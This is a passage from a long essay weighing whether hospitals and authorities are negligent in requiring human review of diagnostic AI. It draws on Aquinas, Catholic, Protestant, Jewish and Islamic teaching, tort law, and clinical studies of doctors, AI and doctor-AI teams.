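Aquinas quotes an old etymology that defines a negligent man as one who fails to choose (*nec eligens*). He has other names for other faults of reasoning, such as "precipitation" for acting without taking counsel. So an official who studies a program's record and then rejects the program may be mistaken or unjust, but is not negligent in Aquinas's sense. Like the verse in James, the charge of negligence applies to a director who keeps using human review out of habit, but not to one who does so on principle.

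### Not knowing, and not wanting to know

A hospital director may have no idea how often the hospital's doctors wrongly override a program. Whether that is an excuse depends on why the director doesn't know. Aquinas describes an archer who takes proper precautions and then kills a passer-by he had no way of expecting. The archer's ignorance excuses him completely, but ignorance of what a person can and ought to know does not. Catholic theologians call this second kind vincible ignorance because reasonable effort would have removed it.

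| Why the person does not know | Example in a hospital | Does it excuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Took proper precautions | The director relied on sound studies that missed a rare fault | Yes |
| Did not take the trouble to learn | The director never asked how the doctors' overrides turned out | Not fully |
| Did not think about it, from passion or habit | The director has the figures but has never considered them | Not fully |
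| Wished not to know, so as to have an excuse | The director forbade an audit for fear of lawsuits | Not fully |
| Did not know, but would have acted in the same way | The director would keep the review whatever an audit showed | No |

Aquinas's example of the last kind is a man who wants to kill his enemy and shoots him, thinking he is shooting a stag. The director's motives are much better, but ignorance is no better an excuse for him, since it made no difference to what either man was willing to do. The same applies to an authority that requires human judgment without exception. If it would forbid delegation whatever the error rates were, it cannot use its ignorance of them as an excuse and has to defend the rule on other grounds.

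According to the Catechism, the official summary of Catholic teaching, people are responsible for an accident caused by their ignorance of traffic laws. Every driver can learn those laws with reasonable effort, but no doctor can read every paper on diagnostic software. A hospital can assign someone to read the main papers, and a health ministry can pay for new studies, so ignorance that excuses the doctor may not excuse them.

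Protestants have a similar duty to find out. According to the Westminster Larger Catechism, a 1647 text that many Presbyterian churches still use, the commandment against killing requires "all careful studies, and lawful endeavors" to preserve life (quoted in *Question 73*, a page that compares catechisms). In the 17th century, "studies" could mean earnest efforts as well as learning, but it is hard to make even an earnest effort to save patients without asking which method saves more of them.

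### Deaths nobody intended

Aquinas holds that a chance killing is not in itself a sin, since nobody chose it. But the killer is guilty if he was doing something unlawful, or something lawful without due care. Aquinas mentions Lamech, a descendant of Cain who, in Jewish tradition, killed a man he mistook for a wild animal. Lamech was guilty because he had not taken enough care to avoid killing someone. Aquinas's article on chance killing appears on the page *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?* in CCEL, an online library of Christian classics.

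Aquinas adds that a person who ought to remove something that leads to a death, and leaves it in place, is in a sense guilty of voluntary homicide. This is closer to the critics' complaint than the helmsman example is. If a required review leads to more deaths than it prevents, the requirement is a hazard, and the people who could remove it are responsible for leaving it in place, but only if they have a duty to remove it and can discover that it is a hazard. According to the Holy See's text, a bad effect that nobody willed counts against a person only if it was foreseeable and avoidable, as when a drunken driver kills someone.

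The main Catholic rule, in no. 2269 of the *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, forbids refusing help to a person in danger and exposing anyone to mortal danger without grave reason. The *Catechism* adds that people who unintentionally bring about a death are still guilty of a grave offense if they acted without proportionate reasons. A hospital that requires human review has reasons, such as keeping someone answerable for each patient, so a Catholic critic must argue both that the requirement leads to deaths and that these reasons are not proportionate to those deaths.

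No. 2269 also supports the critics' argument about statistical lives, because it condemns a society that accepts murderous famines "without efforts to remedy them", although nobody can know in advance who will starve. By the same reasoning, a society could be at fault for accepting thousands of avoidable misdiagnoses or road deaths. But the fault is in making no effort, and a government that trains more radiologists and pays for trials of AI is making an effort, even if critics know of a faster remedy.

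Under no. 2290 of the Catechism, people who endanger themselves or others on the road through drunkenness or a love of speed incur grave guilt, even if nobody dies. Sparrow and Howard compare human drivers to drunk robots, but no. 2290 does not support applying that comparison to a sober person driving carefully to work. It concerns temperance, the virtue that avoids excess, and that person is not indulging in anything. The comparison fits better when someone who has a much safer driverless car available drives for fun, since that person, like the lover of speed, puts others at risk for pleasure.

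Two passages in the USCCB's *Catechism of the Catholic Church* give a defender of human judgment some support, but neither goes very far toward excusing a missed diagnosis. No. 2294 denies that technical efficiency alone can supply principles for research. No. 2289 denies that the life of the body is an absolute value, but it is aimed at people who worship physical perfection and success at sports, and a patient who needs treatment for a brain bleed is not doing that.

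The Westminster text addresses omissions more directly than Aquinas does. The *Westminster Larger Catechism*, as reproduced by garyware.me (2012), lists "neglecting or withdrawing the lawful and necessary means of preservation of life" among the sins forbidden by the commandment against killing. Thomas Vincent, a Puritan minister of the same century, explains in *The Shorter Catechism* that people can be indirectly guilty of murder by withholding such means, which include food, sleep, clothes and "physic" (medicine).

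Whether neglecting a better means is a sin depends largely on the words "lawful" and "necessary". Someone who believes that God forbids handing grave decisions to machines will say that delegation is not a lawful means, so neglecting it is no sin. Critics can't rebut this with error rates, but they can ask which law forbids delegation, since nothing in the Ten Commandments obviously forbids using a program to read a scan. It is harder for them to show that the program is necessary. If a competent radiologist is available, a program may be better without being necessary, though it is plainly necessary for patients whose scans would otherwise go unread.

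### The surer means

Catholic theologians argued for centuries about what people should do when they are unsure whether an act is permissible. Under probabilism, which the Dominican Bartholomew Medina first set out in the 16th century, people may follow a "solidly probable" opinion that an act is allowed, even if the opinion that it is forbidden is more probable. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Probabilism*, an opinion is usually solidly probable if five or six learned and prudent theologians independently hold it. Pascal attacked the system in the *Provincial Letters*, and rivals demanded more certainty, but versions of it lasted.

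Suppose a doctor must choose between a program's diagnosis and her own. The evidence suggests that the program is more reliable, but half a dozen eminent colleagues favor human judgment. Probabilism does not let her follow her colleagues, because probabilists apply their rule only to doubts about whether an act is lawful. People who are bound to reach a particular end must use sure means, and they may not rely on mere probability where another person's established rights are concerned. The Catholic Encyclopedia's examples are salvation, the sacraments and debts.

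Moralists extended the exception to medicine. In *Elements of Moral Theology*, John Elmendorf, an Episcopalian who drew heavily on Aquinas, writes that someone obliged to reach an end may not reject the "surer and safer means" in favor of one that will only probably work. He infers that a physician may not experiment on a patient if medicine already offers remedies that are "morally certain to have good effect".

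Elmendorf's application of the rule favors established treatment over experiments, so it favors the radiologist's reading until the program becomes the surer means. After that, a doctor who prefers her own reading is taking a chance with her patient, and the support of distinguished colleagues is no defense.

Elmendorf also accepts that an uncertain law does not bind the conscience. This principle is little help to a hospital director who argues that no certain law requires hospitals to use AI, because the duty to treat patients properly is certain and only the way to fulfill it is in doubt. It is more useful to a Catholic hospital that wants to let a program diagnose alone. If it is doubtful whether the ban in no. 74 of *Antiqua et Nova* extends from treatment to diagnosis, a probabilist may conclude that it doesn't bind the hospital in diagnosis, as long as the program is also the surer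 means for the patient.

### Warned owners and erring doctors

In Exodus 21, the owner of an ox that kills someone goes free if the ox had never gored before. If the ox habitually gored, and the owner had been warned but did not guard it, he deserves death, though he may pay a ransom instead. The rabbis usually considered an owner warned after three incidents, with witnesses who testified about the ox in front of him.

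A hospital's review process can resemble such an ox. One wrong override does not show that the process is dangerous, because any process fails sometimes. But once several sound audits have found the same pattern and the director has seen them, the hospital has been warned before the next death. Still, the law of the ox is mainly about controlling a dangerous thing that one owns, so Deuteronomy 22:8 is a better model for failing to install a safeguard. It tells anyone who builds a house to put a parapet around the roof, so that nobody falls and brings bloodguilt on the household.

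Jewish law also grades unintended killing, and Maimonides distinguished three degrees. A person who kills through a rare accident faces no penalty. One who kills through ordinary inadvertence is exiled to a city of refuge, which both punishes and protects him. One whose carelessness was close to deliberate, for example by knocking down a wall into a public street without looking, cannot atone by exile, and the city does not protect him. Most mistaken overrides would fall between the first and second degrees, but a director who has seen the audits and does not act on them is closer to the third.

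Yoreh De'ah 336:1, the paragraph of Karo's code that makes healing a duty, also sets special rules for doctors' liability. A doctor who practices without the permission of a rabbinical court must pay for any injury he causes, even if he is an expert. A doctor who has permission and injures a patient by mistake does not have to pay in a human court, but he is still answerable to Heaven. If the patient dies and the doctor learns that he erred, he goes into exile. The usual explanation for the exemption is that few people would practice medicine if they had to pay for every honest mistake.

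On this model, a licensed radiologist who looks carefully at a flagged scan and wrongly dismisses the flag should not have to pay damages, though she may have to answer to God. It is less clear what counts as permission for a program. A regulator's approval is the nearest modern equivalent, and it could reasonably protect a doctor who uses the program with care. But approval cannot transfer the doctor's duty to the program, because a program has no conscience and cannot go into exile.

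Muslim jurists begin from a saying of Muhammad that anyone who practices medicine without being known for it is liable. Ibn al-Qayyim, a 14th-century Hanbali scholar, used the saying to sort doctors by competence and by the kind of mistake they make. An ignorant practitioner who misleads a patient about his skill is liable for the harm, while a skilled doctor who does everything properly is not, even if the patient dies. If a skilled doctor makes an honest error in prescribing and the patient dies, compensation is still due, but scholars disagreed about whether the doctor's kin group or the public treasury should pay it.

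Ghaly extends this idea that a doctor need not be solely liable for an honest error by proposing ways to share liability when AI is used. Ghaly also holds that competence includes skill with medical tools. On this view, as validated AI programs become ordinary tools, a doctor who avoids them and cannot use them becomes less competent, and may eventually resemble the practitioner in the saying. But a doctor who relies on a program without checking how well it performs also falls short of Ghaly's standard.

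Ghaly's account fits harm from using a program better than harm from refusing one, because a regulator who licenses a dangerous device has contributed to an injury, while one who rejects a good device has left people as they were. Classical jurists disagreed about such omissions. Some, particularly in the Maliki and Hanbali schools, held that a person who refuses food or water to someone in desperate need owes compensation if that person dies. A patient who needs a scan read is in a similar position if no one else will read it.

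### Tugboats, custom and malpractice

Civil courts have faced the same problem. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), one of their best-known cases, two American tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio receiver, which would have let the masters hear the forecasts that sent other tugs to shelter. Most owners did not supply receivers, but Judge Learned Hand still found the tugs unseaworthy, reasoning that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

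Hand later turned the idea into a formula. If *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss, then failing to take the precaution is negligent when

*B* < *P* × *L*.

In the invented hospital described earlier, dropping the doctor's review lowers each seriously ill patient's risk of death from 1.2 to 0.8 percent. It also saves the doctors' time, so the burden of dropping it (*B*), counted in money, is negative. On Hand's formula, keeping the review is therefore negligent however little a life is worth. A defender of the review can fairly object that *B* should include the loss of a human decision, but the formula doesn't show how to value that loss.

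American courts have usually been gentler with doctors than with tug owners, judging doctors by what competent colleagues do. *The Physician's Duty to Preserve Life* explains that doctors also rely on custom when they call a treatment "ordinary", meaning that it is accepted practice in their community, while Catholic moralists also consider the hardship for the patient. A standard based on custom protects doctors who avoid AI for as long as most of their colleagues avoid it too. One exception to this standard is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which the Supreme Court of Washington State found two eye doctors negligent for not giving a young woman a cheap, harmless test for glaucoma, although their profession did not routinely test people of her age.

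Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau predicted in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that malpractice law would eventually push doctors toward AI. Once programs were demonstrably better than doctors at diagnosis, a doctor who ignored them would fall below the standard of care, and one who overruled them would take a legal risk. Hospitals would then have little reason to pay for a human opinion. Froomkin and his co-authors feared that new programs would learn mainly from older programs' diagnoses, with no doctors left who could notice when the results got worse, and they wanted the law to require meaningful participation by physicians.

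Their prediction has only partly come true. In 2024, the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many judges but do not bind them, approved a restatement of malpractice law. It still bases the standard of care on what competent doctors do, but gives courts more room to reject an outdated custom. Liability for autonomous systems remains unsettled, as Emanuel complains, so it is too early to say that American law requires doctors to use them.

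Jurors may change their view of what counts as negligence sooner than judges do. In Bernstein and Sheppard's experiment on a missed brain bleed, mock jurors were more forgiving if the radiologist had read the scan first without AI and then again with it. The patient's injury was the same in both versions, but the evidence that the radiologist had taken care was different. Aquinas would also have looked for evidence of care.

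### The doctor, the hospital and the authority

A doctor whose hospital gives her a validated program has a duty to her patients, has access to the program, and ought to know what it is for. If she doesn't look at its output and a patient dies of a bleed it had flagged, all five conditions hold. If she looks at the flag, examines the scan again and still sees nothing, she has made a mistake despite taking care. But a doctor who overrides the program every week can check how those patients fared, and if most of her overrides turn out to be wrong, she can no longer treat the next one as an isolated judgment.

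A hospital that bars the program has less excuse than the doctor, because it can compare results across thousands of patients, but it is also harder to hold to account. In the invented hospital, doctors working alone missed 1,500 seriously ill patients, and the program would have missed 800. The program would therefore have found at least 700 of the patients the doctors missed, and about 70 of those 700 died. But if nobody ran the program on those scans, no family can show that their relative was one of the 70. A court that requires proof in each case may find for the hospital every time. Karo's distinction between human courts and Heaven applies here, since the hospital can be at fault for deaths that no plaintiff could trace to it.

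Barring a program is not always negligent. The hospital may lack staff to maintain it, or may have found that it performs badly on local patients. These reasons are sufficient as long as they are true, and a careful hospital would recheck them when the program or its own circumstances changed.

An authority that forbids delegation, such as a legislature or a church, has a duty of care even though it treats no patients itself, because it limits what those who treat them may do. In the Westminster text's terms, it is "withdrawing" a means, which is at least as serious as neglecting one. Its ban also affects every hospital that obeys it, including those with no specialist to do the work instead.

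Whether such an authority is negligent depends mostly on whether it has asked how many people die because of its ban. When the Vatican issued *Antiqua et Nova* in January 2025, several of the studies that Emanuel cites had not yet appeared, and it would be unfair to blame anyone for ignoring them. The charge of negligence becomes fairer the longer an authority keeps a ban without asking. If it learns the answer and keeps the ban, it has made a deliberate choice, and the dispute is then about its reasons.

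### When using the program is the fault

Adopting a worse means is negligent for the same reasons as refusing a better one. Catholic moralists addressed this problem in the 1960s, when the worry was new drugs. *Human Experimentation* (O'Donnell, 1964), by a Jesuit who taught medical ethics at Georgetown, requires that patients know the full risk and freely consent, that researchers test the procedure on animals first, and that they be able to stop the experiment if it goes wrong. For a diagnostic program, the equivalent of an animal test would be to run it silently on new scans and compare its findings with the doctors' before anyone acts on its output.

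O'Donnell distinguishes replacing a proven treatment with an experimental one from trying an experiment because no proven treatment exists. He has little objection to a desperate operation on someone who is certain to die without it. An imperfect AI program may likewise be acceptable in a clinic that has no radiologist but reckless in a hospital that has six. He also denies that benefits to future patients can justify serious harm to the present one. On this view, a hospital could not excuse a premature switch to AI on the grounds that the AI's early mistakes would improve later versions.

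The law of the ox applies to software most naturally in this setting. A company whose program has repeatedly missed the same kind of tumor is a warned owner, and so is a hospital that has read the reports. The reports about Waymo's cars and school buses were also a warning. A few incidents with shared software can reveal a danger in thousands of places, so there is less excuse for waiting. The rabbis also considered how an ox loses its bad reputation, and one of them held that it must refrain from goring for three days when it has the chance. A company should likewise have to show that an update works on the road or in the clinic before declaring the problem solved.

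Doctors can also be negligent by accepting a program's output without checking it. Aquinas counts it as negligence when someone performs a required act but leaves out something that should go with it. A radiologist who signs 200 reports without opening the images has performed the review in name only. If the hospital relies on her to catch the program's mistakes, she fails in her duty, and her signature is worse than having no reviewer because it leads others to believe that someone checked the images.

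But if the hospital had good evidence that the program does better alone and had openly ended the review, nobody would be relying on the radiologist, and she would have no duty to read the images. The duty would pass to whoever watches the program's overall results. That person would need to notice, for instance, if accuracy fell after the hospital bought new scanners, as Nakamura and colleagues warn it can.

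### How much evidence creates a duty

Not using a better means is a fault only when the evidence supports the specific change that someone failed to make. Critics and defenders often misunderstand each other because they have different changes in mind.

| Alleged fault | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|
| Not testing a program | It has done well on the same task elsewhere |
| Not giving it to doctors as an aid | Doctors with it make fewer serious errors than doctors without it |
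| Requiring a doctor to approve every result | The program alone does less harm than the program with a doctor |
| Leaving cases unread until a specialist is free | Acting on the program's results does less harm than waiting |

In each case, the patients studied should be similar to the hospital's own, the program tested should be the version now on sale, and the comparison should weigh missed cases and false alarms by the harm they do. More than one research group should have found the result, for the same reason that one goring was not enough. The people in charge also need a reasonable time to act on it.

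Collecting such evidence can require many patients. In the invented hospital, 12 percent of cases are missed with review and 8 percent without. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 880 seriously ill patients in each group. In the emergency department mentioned earlier, 176 of 3,902 head scans showed a bleed. If the invented hospital's illness were equally common, researchers would need about 19,500 scans per group to find that many patients. To detect the difference in deaths, only 0.4 percentage points, they would need about 9,700 seriously ill patients per group, or about 215,000 scans.

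No single hospital could easily run the larger study, so it would be harsh to call one negligent for lacking proof that review leads to more deaths. A health ministry could run it, but if the invented figures were true, about 39 more patients would die in the group with review than in the group without. Demanding proof about deaths before anyone acts may therefore itself lead to deaths. Good evidence about missed cases should be enough to create a duty to act where doctors already know that a missed illness often kills and that treatment works, as with a clot in the lung. It should not be enough where a missed case is usually harmless, or where the program's extra findings might lead to dangerous treatment that patients don't need.

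## Diagnosis: does a supervising physician help or harm?

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people in the United States each year. If AI makes far fewer of these errors than doctors do, and supervising doctors reintroduce many of them, then requiring supervision causes deaths. Researchers have often compared AI with doctors, mostly on written cases, but they have less often compared AI alone with AI supervised by a doctor. They rarely follow patients to see who recovers.

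### When adding a person lowers the score

The critics' main evidence that a supervisor does harm is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* It pooled results from 106 experiments, from 2020 to 2023, that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring systems. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is medium. On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

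The result depended on whether people or AI were better at the task. The pair beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but did worse than AI alone by 0.54 where AI was better. One team ran the same experiment with several tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent and the pair 69 percent. When it was identifying birds, the AI also scored 73 percent, but people scored 81 percent and the pair 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

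Emanuel and his co-authors describe this pattern, but most of the experiments were not medical. At least 20 were, according to Medical Economics. In over 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the meta-analysis tests a common form of required human judgment. It provides little evidence about better forms, because only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task. Those three showed a small gain that could easily be due to chance.

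Research on newer AI shows the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but trailed the better of the two working alone, person or AI, by 0.35. Results were better when the person and the AI divided the work, although the analysis cannot show that the division caused the improvement. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons could be checked against AI alone, so most of this research did not test the arrangement the critics favor.

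In a 2025 review of 52 health care studies, Liu and colleagues conclude that teams of doctors and AI "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor beat the better of the two (quoted in Medical Economics). The critics need a stronger result, because a team that only equals the AI does patients no harm. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, the review also found that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed work on to the other. A hospital that asks a doctor to sign off on a program's finished diagnosis may therefore be using one of the worse ways to combine them.

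### Better answers on written cases

The best-known medical experiment of this kind is now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors six written cases based on real patients. Some doctors had only their usual resources, while others could also consult GPT-4, then a leading model. Access to GPT-4 made no clear difference to the doctors' scores, but GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists this experiment with two others that also tested doctors alone, doctors with AI, and AI alone. In one, Goh's team studied decisions about managing patients' care. In the other, McDuff and colleagues at Google asked for ten possible diagnoses in hard published cases.

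| Experiment | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, 2024: diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh, 2025: managing care | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff, 2025: right diagnosis among ten | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

Doctors with AI fell well short of AI alone in diagnosis but almost matched it in managing care. Doctors in the 2024 experiment could consult GPT-4 as they wished, but they did not receive its finished answer to approve or reject. The result therefore shows how little they gained from using AI as an adviser and is only indirect evidence about supervision. Goh and colleagues suggest that doctors may have asked poor questions, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed good advice. Sánchez points out that the experiment tested none of these explanations.

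A better design can recover some of the loss. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial, clinicians used a version of GPT customized for collaboration, which showed them a combined summary of their opinion and the AI's, with a critique of both. Clinicians scored 9.9 points higher than those with conventional resources when the AI gave its opinion first, and 6.8 points higher when it gave a second opinion. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors with a live AI assistant did not differ significantly from AI alone, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large advantage for either. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled earlier trials and found that clinicians with AI did not always beat AI alone. They consider the evidence preliminary and want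 larger trials in real clinics.

Other studies compare AI alone with doctors alone, so they test only whether AI makes fewer errors. Google's AMIE got its first-choice diagnosis right in 78 percent of the 159 simulated consultations, compared with 66 percent for 20 primary-care doctors. In a 2026 study of care over several visits, also with actors as patients, a later version of AMIE produced an appropriate plan for the first visit in 95 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for doctors. The doctors had to work by text chat, which was unfamiliar to them and ruled out a physical examination.

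Microsoft tested AI and doctors on a harder task. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into puzzles. The player starts with a few sentences about the patient and must ask for any further facts and order any tests, at a price. Microsoft's system, which uses one model to simulate a panel of five doctors, solved about 80 percent of the cases, or 85.5 percent when cost was given less weight. On the 56 most recent cases, 21 doctors averaged 19.9 percent, and the best reached 41 percent.

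Microsoft's team barred the doctors from consulting colleagues, books or the internet because they could have found the published cases online. The doctors were also all generalists, who would normally send such patients to a specialist. Because none of the patients was healthy, the experiment could not measure false alarms, and a system that excels at finding rare diseases might also diagnose them in people who don't have them.

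The newest comparisons use records of real emergency patients. In *Science* in 2026, Brodeur and colleagues gave the written records of 76 such patients to OpenAI's o1 model and to doctors. At triage, when little is known, the model named the right diagnosis or something very close in 67.1 percent of cases, and the doctors in 55.3 percent. In *Nature* the same year, Ferber and colleagues let AI agents question simulated patients, order tests and make diagnoses using old hospital records. On the 311 cases that doctors also attempted, the AI was right 87.8 percent of the time and the doctors 78.1 percent, although only eight diseases were possible.

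Together, these studies, all of older models, are strong evidence that AI errs less often than doctors when diagnosing from text. But its errors are not necessarily less dangerous. In a 2025 test of 31 models on 100 real requests for specialist advice, also listed in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, the worst result was potentially severe harm in 22.2 percent of cases. The models' safety was only moderately related to their scores on knowledge tests.

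### AI meets real patients

The most careful test of AMIE outside a simulation took place at a primary-care clinic in Boston in 2025. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients described their symptoms to AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if it became dangerous. No physician had to do so, though one corrected a statement that described a patient's past operation as upcoming.

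AMIE's first choice matched the final diagnosis in 56 percent of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and its list of up to seven possibilities included the diagnosis in 90 percent. The first figure is well below the 78 percent that an earlier version achieved with actors. That is a reason to distrust simulations, but it does not show that the clinic's doctors did better, because the researchers did not calculate the same figure for them. Physicians rated both sets of diagnoses and treatment plans without being told which were AMIE's. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but judged the doctors' plans more practical and better value for money.

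The comparison was uneven. The doctors saw the patients themselves, and most of those who answered a survey had read AMIE's notes first, so the study roughly compared AI alone with doctors using AI. No test had confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, and it often rested on the judgment of the doctor being compared with AMIE. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnancies and mental health complaints, and it measured the quality of diagnoses and plans, not whether patients got better.

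A study of the company K Health's AI comes closer to testing what happens when a doctor departs from a program's recommendation. Shahriar reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* that researchers examined 461 online urgent-care visits in which the AI offered a diagnosis and treatment before the patient saw a doctor. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal or reasonable in 86 percent of the cases they assessed, and the doctors' final decisions in 79 percent. In 111 of the 199 visits where the two differed, at least one recommendation was inadequate or potentially harmful. The doctor's was worse in 71 of those visits and the AI's in 40.

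A doctor may differ from a recommendation without having read it, so some of the differences may not have been overrides. If they all were, doctors did harm more often than good, and review would fail the condition set out earlier, that more than half of overrides must be right. Shahriar also notes that the reviewers knew which recommendations were the AI's, that eight of the study's authors worked for the company, and that the researchers dropped 133 visits because the AI was not confident enough to advise. Patients in those visits would have needed the doctor. The study is a weak reason to doubt the value of review for coughs and urinary infections.

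Ranji's reply to the *JAMA* essay applies to all these studies. Researchers who measure the quality of care distinguish processes, such as making a diagnosis, from outcomes, such as whether the patient recovers. Ranji warns that hospitals have often adopted measures of process that had little to do with outcomes. In the Kenyan trial he cites, AI improved clinicians' records but did not reduce treatment failure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers have usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than patients' outcomes.

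Ranji is right that critics have not shown that AI alone saves lives. But the same standard applies to the supervising doctor, whose effect on outcomes is just as untested. The link between process and outcome is also not always weak. For example, a missed clot in the lung is often fatal.

Prasad is impatient with both sides because they argue about what AI will do in the future, while useful medical debates are about what to do in the clinic tomorrow. His complaint suggests a trial that would settle the matter, though he does not describe one. Researchers would choose a single task, randomly assign patients to the AI's decision with or without a doctor's approval, and follow them. The AI should work from patients' records as they are, as the reader who replied to Prasad suggests. Nothing described so far comes close to such a trial.

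### Breast screening with fewer radiologists

The strongest evidence from real care concerns mammograms. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each one. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Every mammogram in both groups therefore had at least one human reader, but in the AI group the program's score determined whether it had a second.

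Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, while radiologists' reading work fell by 44 percent with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, including interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next. The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms.

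The trial did not measure deaths, and finding an extra cancer does not always save a life. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but was followed by only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save some women, but others may have had tumors that would never have harmed them.

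MASAI, often cited as a victory for AI, does show that AI with fewer radiologists is better than two radiologists without AI. But it is weaker evidence against requiring human judgment than it seems, because it had no group in which AI read alone and none in which two radiologists read every scan with AI's help. It therefore does not show that the first radiologist was unnecessary or that the second did any harm.

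*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* gives some idea of what the remaining radiologist contributes. On past mammograms from Norway, the newer version of a program gave its highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. A clinic that let the program clear every mammogram with a lower score would risk missing the other 6.5 percent. But the program also gave its highest score to 44.5 percent of the interval cancers, which the radiologists had not caught. Whether the program alone would find more cancers overall depends on how many of its high scores a clinic could follow up, since many healthy women receive them too.

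The example of delegation in real care involves a different organ, the eye. Sánchez describes a trial in which a program checked 900 people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, without any specialist reading the images. It found 87.2 percent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of patients without the disease. The trial measured diagnoses against a reference standard and did not compare the program with the same program under supervision. It shows that a program can do a narrow job acceptably alone, which is enough to justify using it where patients would otherwise go unchecked.

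### Why review fails

One reason is that doctors distrust correct advice. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School and his colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of them on one measure and 90 percent on another, but on average the radiologists did no better when they saw its output. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports Rajpurkar's explanation that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. AI helped when it was confident and the radiologist was not. Rajpurkar therefore proposes that AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure.

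The opposite failure is accepting wrong advice. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was a new AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among the least experienced readers and from 82 percent to 46 percent among the most experienced. In a smaller study, ten British screening readers used an AI that had failed to mark certain cancers. They found 39 percent of those cancers with the AI and 71 percent without it. Training may not be enough to prevent this. Forty-four doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when researchers planted serious errors in the AI's suggestions.

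These experiments exaggerate the problem, because programs in clinical use are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. Doctors may also be no more easily misled by machines than by one another. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same bad advice misled doctors about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

Of the two failures, distrust and excessive trust, only distrust supports the claim that supervision does harm. A doctor who accepts every diagnosis adds no errors, but gives patients none of the protection that review was meant to provide. Evidence of excessive trust therefore weakens the case for human review without showing that review causes deaths.

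Lack of time makes both failures more likely. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *The BMJ*, 2026) describes a doctor who sees a harmless cyst in a patient's thyroid, while an AI flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Rejecting it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and risking a lawsuit if the AI was right. A busy doctor therefore has a reason to accept the flag even when she is confident it is wrong. Regulators in the United States and Europe and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues think these bodies are asking people whose attention is already at its limit to guarantee the safety of systems they cannot inspect.

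Some of a program's failures are hard to notice for a doctor who sees one alert at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers checked it across 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. So a hospital can't assume that a program is better than its doctors just because many other hospitals have bought it.

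Toro-Tobon and colleagues object mainly to moving responsibility for safety from the companies that build AI to the doctors who use it, and do not argue that AI should work unsupervised. But if doctors cannot reliably catch a program's errors, hospitals should hold it to the standard it would have to meet if it worked unsupervised. A doctor's approval of each result may be unnecessary if the program meets that standard, and is not enough to make the program safe if it doesn't. Relying on AI may also weaken doctors' skills. At four Polish centers, the share of colonoscopies done without AI in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after the centers introduced AI, though other changes in those months could explain the drop.

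### Utah removes the doctor in stages

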